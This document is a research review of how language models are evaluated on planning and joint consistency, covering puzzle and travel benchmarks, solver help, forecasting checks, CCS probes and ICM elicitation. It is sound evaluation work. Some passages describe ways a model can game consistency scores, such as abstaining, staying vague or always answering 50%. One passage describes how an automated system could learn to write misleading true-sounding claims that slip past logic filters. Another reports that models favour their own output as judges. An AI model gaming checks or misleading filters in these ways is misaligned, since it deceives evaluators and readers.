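In *Verifiable Efficiency Limits of Innate LLM Planning in Sliding Puzzles* (2026), models had to solve sliding puzzles by writing out a full list of moves without tools or feedback. GPT-6 Astra, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Opus 5.5 each produced legal and complete solutions in all 960 main trials. Their solutions differed in length. Astra's averaged 8.3 moves more than the shortest possible, and Opus 5.5's averaged 13.0 more. GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier model, produced legal and complete solutions about 84% of the time.

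The first ZebraLogic and SATBench results are from early 2025, before any of these models, and are probably a poor guide to what the best models can do now. *SAT-RL* (2026) lists newer puzzle collections that make memorized answers less useful or cover more types of puzzle. AutoLogi generates its puzzles automatically, HardcoreLogic adds unusual games, and Enigmata covers 36 families of puzzles.

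TravelPlanner scores have risen a lot, but many plans still fail. *CARL* (2026) reports that a model rewarded during training for paying attention to constraints had 56.1% of its plans pass, compared with 10.0% for o1-preview and 12.2% for DeepSeek-R1. Zhao and colleagues raised a 30-billion-parameter Qwen model's average pass rate on TravelPlanner from 28.9% to 46.9% by training it on just 300 of their own planning problems.

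*TREK* (Qi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) is a harder successor, with 533 possible trips and 267 impossible ones. A program scores every answer, and each task has a reference answer with a perfect score. GPT-5.6 produced a fully correct plan for 46.2% of the possible trips, while the median of the 15 models was 6.6%. It refused 97.0% of the impossible trips for the right reason, such as a missing flight or a budget that was too low. The study didn't include any Claude models.

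Most of GPT-5.6's failures involved needs that the traveller hadn't stated. The program has a list of facilities for each type of traveller, such as families with children or elderly people, and GPT-5.6 failed to provide for these needs in 53.7% of the tasks where they applied. On every other type of constraint, it succeeded at least 86.7% of the time. The 46.2% therefore reflects the model's ability to guess what a traveller needs as much as its ability to combine constraints.

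*DeepPlanning* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) tests planning for shopping as well as travel, with limits on time and money for the whole plan. Its abstract reports that even the best agents struggle.

### Working alone or with a solver

Once someone has written the constraints of a ZebraLogic, SATBench or TRACE question in a formal language, a solver can find the exact answer. Zhou et al. and Wei et al. want to measure unaided reasoning, so they don't let models use a solver. Someone who only needs a valid schedule has no reason to forbid one.

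The benefit depends on the model, the task and the formal language. The next table combines two studies. The first three rows show GPT-5-mini's results on Natural Plan, alone and with a system of agents that uses PDDL, a language that describes what each action requires and changes. The last row comes from *Robust Asynchronous Planning via Auto-Formalization* (2026), which compares PDDL with constraints for CP-SAT, a solver often used for scheduling, on plans in which some actions can run at the same time.

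| Task | Model alone | With PDDL | With CP-SAT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scheduling work meetings | 88% | 93.3% | – |
| Meeting friends | 24% | 53.3% | – |
| Trips | 2% | 8.0% | – |
| Plans with 100 actions | 5% | 0% | 83% |

PDDL failed on the long plans because the PDDL that the models wrote kept only about 10% of the dependencies between actions, such as one having to finish before another starts. Their CP-SAT constraints kept more than 99%.

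Changes to a plan cause a similar problem. When something unexpected happened partway through the plan, the CP-SAT solver succeeded 46.1% of the time if the language model rewrote all the constraints, and 84.5% of the time if the language model changed only the affected ones.

Stronger models may gain little from this help. On Natural Plan, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3 Flash working alone did as well as the PDDL system. Tools can also improve one part of a plan more than others. In a preliminary test for *TravelEval* (2026), a Claude Code agent kept to the budget in more than half of its plans. It did better than a plain Claude model on cost and accuracy but slightly worse on the other measures. However, the two used different versions of Claude.

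### Constraints from a model's own sentences

These tests leave out a central difficulty of open writing, where nobody lists the constraints. If a model writes in chapter 2 that Ana has sold her car, she can't drive it to the coast in chapter 9. The model has to notice that the earlier sentence limits what can happen later, and apply that limit when it matters without being reminded.

Some planning tests come closer to this. *Trip+* (2026) spreads a traveller's requests over a conversation and checks whether later plans still respect the earlier requests. Agents' plans often did not. *HiMAP-Travel* (2026) suggests a reason, which it calls "constraint drift". As the text grows, a model may give less weight to the original budget and more to making each step fit the previous one. This is a hypothesis, but it would apply at least as much to a detail in the middle of a story as to a budget at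 the top of a prompt.

None of these studies tests the same models on both stated and self-created constraints, but results from separate studies suggest that skill with puzzles doesn't always carry over to stories. On ZebraLogic, o1 solved 81.0% of the puzzles and Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved 36.2%. But when Ahuja and colleagues asked models whether short stories contained a continuity error, Claude 3.5 Sonnet was right 76% of the time and o1 70%. This is weak evidence about writing, because the models were judging stories they hadn't written.

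For a direct comparison, a tester could have a model write a story set in an invented seaside town that mentions the prices, opening hours and travel times of ten places. Several chapters later, the tester would ask the model to plan a character's weekend in the town on a fixed budget. In a separate conversation, the same model would plan the same weekend from a list of those facts. One program could score both plans, and the difference in pass rates would measure how much worse the model does when the constraints are in its own earlier text.

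## Whether joint consistency is evidence of truth

Most of the studies so far had an answer key, so researchers could check whether consistent answers were also correct. Often there is no answer key, for example when the questions are about the future or the model is better at the task than anyone who could grade it. A tester can still look for contradictions, because claims that cannot all be true must include a false one. Finding no contradictions is harder to interpret.

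### What a contradiction proves

In *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks*, Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr (2023) tested models on decisions that people cannot easily grade. Each test relies on a rule about how the correct answers relate to each other. For example, a football team must survive the group stage to win the World Cup. If a model gives Argentina a 50% chance of winning but only a 40% chance of surviving the group stage, at least one forecast is wrong, although the test doesn't show which.

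They first tested Leela Chess Zero, a program that plays chess better than any human. It rates each position from −1 (a certain loss) to 1 (a certain win). No person can tell whether a rating of 0.3 is right, but any chess player knows that some pairs of positions should get the same rating. Giving each side the other's pieces shouldn't change the rating, and neither should rotating the board if there are no pawns and no castling. The rating should also stay the same after a player makes the only legal move, and nearly the same after the best move.

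The table gives the share of positions where two ratings that should match differed by more than a certain amount.

| Check | Positions | Over 0.05 | Over 0.25 | Over 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rotating or reflecting the board | 200,000 | 20.2% | 0.6% | 0.09% |
| Playing the recommended move | 400,000 | 19.5% | 0.2% | 0.03% |
| Playing the only legal move | 400,000 | 6.3% | 0.05% | 0.01% |
| Swapping the two sides | 400,000 | 0.4% | 0.01% | under 0.01% |

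Large errors were rare, occurring in about 180 of the 200,000 positions (0.09%). In one position from a master-level game, Leela estimated Black's chance of winning at 68% and recommended a move. After that move, its estimate was 0%. A program that searched for errors found up to nine times as many as random sampling did.

Fluri and colleagues then asked two OpenAI models for forecasts and counted violations of more than 0.2 on a scale from 0 to 1. For the last column, they prompted GPT-4 to write the opposite question first and answer both together.

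| Rule | GPT-3.5-turbo | GPT-4 | GPT-4, opposite question |
|---|---|---|---|
| An event and its negation add up to 100% | 52.6% | 10.9% | 2.9% |
| Rewording a question doesn't change the forecast | 30.8% | 12.5% | 17.3% |
| Records and running totals never go backwards | 42.0% | 16.0% | – |
| Conditional probabilities obey Bayes' rule | 68.6% | 58.8% | 68.6% |

The prompt reduced violations of the rule it targeted but not of the others. (Violations in the other two rows rose by about five each, which may be due to chance.) A model trained to pass one consistency check may therefore still fail another.

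In a third test, GPT-3.5-turbo decided whether to grant bail to 1,560 suspects. In only 78 cases (5%), it refused bail but then granted it when the researchers made the suspect's criminal record worse. Fluri and colleagues suggest that the model applied a simple rule because each case had only a few features. They add that such decisions are not necessarily correct. For example, a model that refused bail to everyone would never be inconsistent in this way.

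### What a passed test proves

A more elaborate example comes from *Can LLMs Rank?*, by Pokharel, Farabi and colleagues (2026). They had language models compare people two at a time to decide who most urgently needs housing or emergency care. If a model puts Ana before Ben, Ben before Carla, and Carla before Ana, no ranking fits its answers. The coefficient of consistency is

1 − (circles of three found ÷ largest possible number of such circles).

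Five people allow at most five circles, so a model whose answers contain one circle scores 0.8. A program that puts the names in random order and uses that order to answer every comparison scores a perfect 1, although its ranking has nothing to do with need. Running the program again would show the problem, because the second ranking would be different. But repetition doesn't detect a model that always favours the same people for a bad reason. Pokharel and colleagues acknowledge that neither of their measures can detect a consistent bias.

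The same problem came up earlier with timelines and causal claims, which can also be consistent but wrong.

A passed test can still be evidence, and we can calculate how much. Assuming that the background assumptions are right and the checker raises no false alarms, a set of true claims always passes. Therefore

share of passing sets that are entirely true = share of all sets that are entirely true ÷ share of all sets that pass.

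A consistency test is informative only if sets containing a false claim often fail it. Suppose 30% of a model's answer sets are entirely true and 60% are consistent. Every entirely true set is consistent, so passing the test raises the probability that a set is entirely true from 30% to 50%. If 95% of the sets are consistent, passing raises it only to about 32%.

Repaired answers need separate evidence that they are true. If a solver raises the share of consistent sets from 60% to 95% without making more sets true, consistency becomes weaker evidence of truth.

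Adding claims that someone has already verified makes the test stricter. Suppose Ana changes her story and says she left on Saturday evening, drove for three days and arrived on Tuesday evening. Her account is consistent by itself, but it conflicts with a toll receipt that places her car only an hour's drive from her home town on Monday morning. Professional fact-checkers work in much the same way. According to an ethnography that Kekatos and colleagues describe, they establish truth by comparing a claim with a web of accepted sources, because they can rarely compare it directly with the world.

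### Forecasts and guaranteed bets

The rules of probability can be used to measure how inconsistent a set of forecasts is. Suppose a model gives an event a probability of 0.6 and its negation 0.5. By those figures, €0.60 is a fair price for a ticket that pays €1 if the event happens, and €0.50 is a fair price for one that pays €1 if it doesn't. A bettor who sells the model both tickets receives €1.10. Exactly one ticket pays out, so the bettor pays €1 and keeps €0.10 whatever happens. If the two probabilities added up to less than 1, the bettor would buy both tickets instead.

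In *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*, Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2024) use the largest profit a bettor can guarantee as their measure of inconsistency. Their bettor trades with a market maker, a program that adjusts its prices after each trade, so the profit is smaller than in the simple bet. For an event with probability p and a negation with probability q, it is

−2 × ln(√(p(1 − q)) + √((1 − p)q)).

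With p = 0.6 and q = 0.5, this gives −2 × ln(0.5477 + 0.4472) ≈ 0.01. The bettor trades until the prices reach about 0.55 and 0.45, where they add up to 1 and no guaranteed profit remains. Paleka and colleagues count any value of 0.01 or more as a violation.

The formula penalizes errors more heavily when the probabilities are near 0 or 1. Probabilities of 0.89 and 0.01 are also 0.10 away from adding up to 1, but they score about 0.057. This makes sense because a forecaster who says 1% instead of 11% has made a much larger mistake than one who says 50% instead of 60%.

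They applied ten checks to forecasters built on eight language models, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1-preview. They compared the results with each forecaster's Brier score, which is the average squared difference between its forecasts and the outcomes (1 if the event happened, 0 if not). Lower scores are better, and a forecaster that always answers 50% scores 0.25. A positive correlation in the table means that less consistent forecasters also tended to be less accurate. The last column shows the result of applying each rule to a program that answers 50% to everything.

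| Check | Rule | Correlation, prediction-market questions | Correlation, news questions | Does "always 50%" pass? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Negation | P(A) + P(not A) = 1 | 0.60 | −0.36 | Yes |
| Paraphrase | Both wordings get the same probability | 0.57 | 0.13 | Yes |
| Consequence | If A implies B, P(A) ≤ P(B) | 0.51 | 0.21 | Yes |
| And–or | P(A) + P(B) = P(A or B) + P(A and B) | 0.20 | 0.02 | Yes |
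| And | P(A and B) is at most the smaller of P(A) and P(B), and at least P(A) + P(B) − 1 | 0.68 | 0.54 | Yes |
| Or | P(A or B) is at least the larger of P(A) and P(B), and at most their sum | 0.14 | −0.24 | Yes |
| But | P(A or B) = P(A) + P(B and not A) | 0.20 | 0.63 | No |
| Conditional | P(A) × P(B given A) = P(A and B) | 0.92 | 0.71 | No |
| Two conditionals | P(A) × P(B given A) × P(C given A and B) = P(A and B and C) | 0.78 | 0.75 | No |
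| Expected evidence | P(A) is the average of P(A given B) and P(A given not B), weighted by the chance of B | 0.20 | −0.11 | Yes |
| All ten | – | 0.62 | 0.49 | – |

The program that always answers 50% passes seven of the ten checks. It fails both of the checks that multiply conditional probabilities, and those two had the highest correlations with accuracy on both sets of questions. A likely reason is that a forecaster can't pass them by giving the same cautious answer to every question.

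The overall correlations are limited evidence because better models tend to be both more consistent and more accurate, so almost any test of ability should correlate with forecasting skill. The forecasters' error rates on MMLU, a general knowledge exam, had correlations of 0.55 and 0.38 with their Brier scores, only slightly below the 0.62 and 0.49 for consistency. A second consistency measure in the same study, based on how far forecasts depart from those of a coherent forecaster with random noise, had higher correlations of 0.85 and 0.66. All these figures compare forecasters with one another, so they may help a tester choose between two models, but they don't show whether a particular forecast is right.

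Paleka and colleagues also tried to improve GPT-4o-mini's forecasts by replacing them with the prices at which the bettor stops trading. This made the forecasts more consistent on the checks used for the adjustment, but not reliably on others, and it didn't reliably make them more accurate. The earlier example shows why accuracy may not improve. Changing 0.6 and 0.5 to 0.55 and 0.45 removes the contradiction, but if the event happens, the first forecast is now less accurate and the second more accurate.

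### Searching for truth inside a model

Some researchers have tried to use consistency to find true answers, on the theory that few things other than truth would satisfy its rules. Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, looked for it in a model's activations, the numbers it computes while processing text. Their method, contrast-consistent search (CCS), works as follows:

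1. Write each question with both answers, such as "Are cats mammals? Yes" and "Are cats mammals? No".
2. Record the model's activations for each version, and subtract the average for all "Yes" texts or all "No" texts, so that the final word itself matters less.
3. Train a probe, a small formula that turns the activations into a probability that the text is true.

The training uses no correct answers. If the probe gives the "Yes" version a probability of p and the "No" version q, it reduces

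(p − (1 − q))² + min(p, q)².

The first part of the loss is zero when the probabilities of a claim and its negation add up to 1. The probe could achieve this by assigning 0.5 to everything, so the second part adds the square of the smaller probability. Probabilities of 0.9 and 0.2 give a loss of 0.01 + 0.04 = 0.05, while 0.5 and 0.5 give 0 + 0.25 = 0.25.

Averaged over five models and ten datasets, CCS answered 71.2% of questions correctly, compared with 67.2% for asking the models directly and correcting for a preference for one answer. A similar probe trained with the correct answers reached 83.7%. The most promising result came from prompts that began with wrong answers, which lowered the accuracy of one model, UnifiedQA, from 80.4% to 70.9%. CCS still answered 83.8% of the questions correctly.

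However, Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023) proved in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* that any yes-or-no property of the questions can satisfy the test perfectly. For example, a probe that answers "yes" whenever a question contains a digit is right about "Is 2 + 2 = 4?" (p = 1, q = 0) and wrong about "Are cats mammals?" (p = 0, q = 1), but both parts of the formula are zero for both questions.

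The proof shows only that such probes are possible, so Farquhar and colleagues also tested whether training finds them. They added the word "Banana" or "Shed" at random to the end of prompts about film reviews. Many CCS probes then learned to tell the two words apart, and accuracy on whether the review was positive fell to 50%, the same as guessing. When the prompts included the opinion of a character called Alice, the probes predicted her opinion instead of the review's.

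In a subtler version, the prompt showed Alice giving wrong answers about companies because she dislikes capitalism. Almost half of the probes then gave her wrong answer for new texts about companies but answered well on other topics. These probes differed from the rest only in their random starting values, so the consistency rule gave no reason to prefer one group.

Adding more rules of logic may not solve this. A language model has to predict what many different people would write, so it probably represents their beliefs too, and a person's false beliefs can be as consistent as true ones. Farquhar and colleagues also found that CCS made much the same predictions as a standard statistical method that ignores consistency and finds the largest difference in the activations. This suggests that CCS worked in the original experiments mainly because truth happened to be prominent in them. *Cluster-norm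 for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (2024) groups similar activations and normalizes each group separately to reduce the influence of other prominent features.

### Labels that predict one another

Internal coherence maximization (ICM) works with a model's answers instead of its activations. Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, use it to label examples as true or false without human help, then train the model on those labels. The method looks for the labels with the highest score on

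α × mutual predictability − number of contradictions,

where α sets the balance between the two. To measure mutual predictability, the program hides one label at a time and records the probability that the model gives to it after seeing all the others. It then adds up the logarithms of these probabilities. For 100 labels, the total is about −11 if each has a probability of 0.9 and about −51 if each has 0.6. Labels that follow a single idea the model understands, such as "this solution is correct", therefore score well.

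Trying every combination is impossible, so the program builds up the labels gradually:

1. It labels about eight examples at random and removes any contradictions.
2. It picks an example and gives it the label that the model considers most likely, given the others.
3. If two labels now contradict each other, it tries the consistent alternatives for that pair and keeps the best.
4. It keeps the change if the score rises. If the score falls, it sometimes keeps the change anyway, but less often as the search goes on.

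In preliminary tests, the search often got stuck in a poor solution when every example started with a random label, and it gave almost random results when it started with no labels. Penalizing contradictions in the score wasn't enough, so step 3 repairs them directly.

The contradiction rule has the limited role of preventing the program from giving every example the same label, which would be highly predictable. For maths problems, the rule is that two different answers can't both be true, so the program can't label every answer true, but it could still label every answer false. The other parts of the search evidently avoided that outcome, since ICM did as well as training on correct labels on both maths solutions and TruthfulQA.

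ICM also did better than labels from crowd workers on a dataset about which of two replies is more helpful and harmless. Wen and colleagues then used ICM to train an assistant based on Claude Sonnet 4. A scoring model rated this assistant about as highly on average as one trained with human labels, with higher scores for chat and safety and lower scores for maths and coding.

In one experiment, people and models guessed which of two blog posts a man had written. The human labels never contradicted each other, but only 60% were right on the test examples, compared with 80% for ICM. In another, the researchers decided that a poem was better if it mentioned the sun. ICM did no better than guessing, because the model had no reason to think that "better" meant this. Consistency can pick out an idea that the model already has and that stands out in the examples, but it can't show the model which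 idea the tester wants.

*Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization* (2026) gives a theoretical reason why such methods can still find true answers. A model starts with what it learned from a huge amount of text, and coherence favours answers that fit this knowledge. The search uses no labels, but the training text supplies outside information, which answers the objection that coherence alone is not evidence of truth. The same reasoning implies that errors may survive if they fit well with the training text.

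Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026), in *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, tested several label-free methods under harder conditions. These included CCS and a cheaper relative of ICM that had produced similarly accurate labels. They changed three things:

- **A more prominent feature.** Political statements had labels for truth and for political leaning. Most methods picked up the political leaning even when the prompt asked about truth.
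- **Unbalanced examples.** In one test, 99% or 100% of the training examples were safe computer commands, and the methods then had to recognize malicious ones.
- **Questions without a factual answer.** The researchers mixed maths solutions with political opinions, to see whether the methods would be confident only about the maths.

No method did reliably well on any of the three. Combining several methods, or adding labelled examples of an easier task, helped only partly. The researchers used a substitute for ICM, so the results are only indirect evidence about ICM. But the difficulty with prominent features is the same one that appeared with the sun poems.

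### How to score well without being right

A consistency score can also rise because a model makes fewer or weaker claims, or because its later claims agree with an earlier mistake. A test needs a separate control for each of these causes.

| Shortcut | Example | Control |
|---|---|---|
| Writing little | A one-sentence account of Ana's trip | List the facts that the text must include, and report length with the score |
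| Being vague | "Ana travelled recently" | Ask questions with definite answers, and count how many the text settles |
| Abstaining | "Unknown" to every question | Include questions that the facts settle, and report accuracy on them |
| Deleting claims | A repair that keeps 3 claims out of 30 | Report the share of sound claims that the repair kept |
| Repeating an early error | A wrong departure date that all later dates fit | Ask in separate conversations, vary the order, and include questions with known answers |
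| Giving one safe answer | A 50% chance for every event | Include a rule that a constant answer breaks |

Repeated errors are the hardest to detect. If a model wrongly says that Ana left on Saturday, it can keep its later answers in that conversation consistent with the mistake. Asking each question in a separate conversation hides the earlier answer from the model, but the model may make the same mistake each time, and then only an outside fact can reveal it.

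A few questions with known answers give a rough check on accuracy. If a tester mixes 20 of them into a set of 200 and the model gets 12 of the 20 right, its accuracy on the whole set is probably between about 40% and 80%. That range is wide, but the check would distinguish a consistent model that is mostly right from one that is mostly wrong. The estimate applies to the other questions only if the known ones resemble them.

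A tester can run simple programs through the test before using it on a model. One could always answer "unknown", another could always give the same probability, and a third could return the shortest permitted text. If any of these gets a high consistency score, the tester can't rank models by that score alone.

### When sound claims mislead

A claim that follows from true statements can still leave readers with a false belief. Chan, Gaizauskas and Zhao (2026), in *Logical Soundness Is Not a Reliable Criterion for Neurosymbolic Fact-Checking with LLMs*, start from the true statement that tariffs for France will go up 10%. Each claim on the left follows from it in standard logic.

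| Claim | What readers are likely to infer |
|---|---|
| Tariffs for France or some other European countries will go up 10%. | Other countries' tariffs may go up. |
| If interest rates don't fall, tariffs for France will go up 10%. | If interest rates do fall, the tariffs won't go up. |
| Tariffs for France may go up 10%. | They may not go up. |

A solver or a consistency check would accept all three claims, because none contradicts the original statement. But the original statement supports none of the inferences on the right, and it contradicts the last one.

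The same can happen in a story. "John had a fight with Marilyn and decided to break up with her" suggests that the fight came first. If an earlier page says that he decided before the fight, an extractor that records only the literal meaning will miss the inconsistency.

Chan and colleagues propose having a language model list what readers would probably infer from a claim. A solver would then check each inference, and the claim's score would depend on how many the solver could confirm. They report no experiment with this method. The method would also need care, because many reasonable inferences are not logically valid. Most people who read "the central bank may raise interest rates" reasonably conclude that it might not raise them, but a strict solver wouldn't confirm this.

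An automated system could learn to write misleading compound sentences because those get past a logic-based filter. This answers the objection that people who want to deceive prefer simple false statements to complicated true ones. Showing readers the solver's reasoning wouldn't necessarily help, since many wouldn't read it or notice the problem.

This criticism matters less for arithmetic. If a drive takes 72 hours and a story leaves only 36 for it, the story is impossible whatever readers infer from it. Most of Chan and colleagues' examples depend on words such as "or", "if" and "may", whose everyday meaning differs from their meaning in logic. Numbers can still mislead. "The weekend costs at least €100" is true of a plan that costs €220, but someone with €150 might book the weekend after reading it.

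If a tester adds likely inferences to the list of claims as assumptions, any conflict that relies on such an inference is weaker than a conflict between explicit statements, because the writer can reject the inference without changing the text.

### How to read older scores

Many of these studies tested models that are no longer current, and some of the findings probably no longer hold. In *The shelf life of LLM findings*, Queen and Zou (2026) retested 50 widely cited findings about language models on 20 models released between July 2024 and September 2026. For each finding, they fitted a trend and estimated how much of the original effect remained at the end of September 2026. They counted a finding as "expired" if a fifth of the effect or less remained.

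| Result | Findings | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Expired | 22 | 44% |
| Weakened | 17 | 34% |
| Persisted | 8 | 16% |
| Strengthened | 3 | 6% |

In 2023, 55% of the references that ChatGPT supplied for short literature reviews were fake. Given the same prompts, GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5 rarely invented any. Most of the findings that no longer hold were failures of ability like this one, such as miscounting letters or overlooking a fact in the middle of a long text. By analogy, older estimates of how often models miss contradictions in long stories are probably too high for current models.

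Problems with connecting facts have lasted longer than problems with counting letters. The "reversal curse", where a model that has learned "A is B" fails to answer questions that require "B is A", has weakened but still occurs. Models also still have difficulty with questions that require two linked facts. These problems are closer to joint consistency than letter counting is, so a tester shouldn't assume that contradictions between related answers have disappeared.

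The evidence that models prefer their own output when acting as judges has grown stronger. This bias affects any consistency study in which the same model writes or selects the material and then grades it, as GPT-4 did in the FactTrack experiment. A newer judge may spot contradictions better and still favour its own text.

A recent study may have tested old models. *When Technology Outruns Science* (2026) examined 1,845 publications that compared language models, and found that the median model was 474 days old when the results appeared online. Most of the publications were journal articles. For preprints, the median was 226 days in 2024.

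No single adjustment can correct old scores, because different kinds of error decline at different rates. Between GPT-3.5-turbo and GPT-4, strong violations of the negation rule fell by about four fifths, while violations of Bayes' rule fell by only about a seventh. Mathematical results don't become outdated. The proof about CCS applies to any model, and a program that always answers 50% will still pass the same seven checks. When a result depends on a model's ability, the tester has to repeat the original test on the model in question. Queen and Zou classify a finding by its overall trend, so an effect they class as expired can still be strong in individual models.
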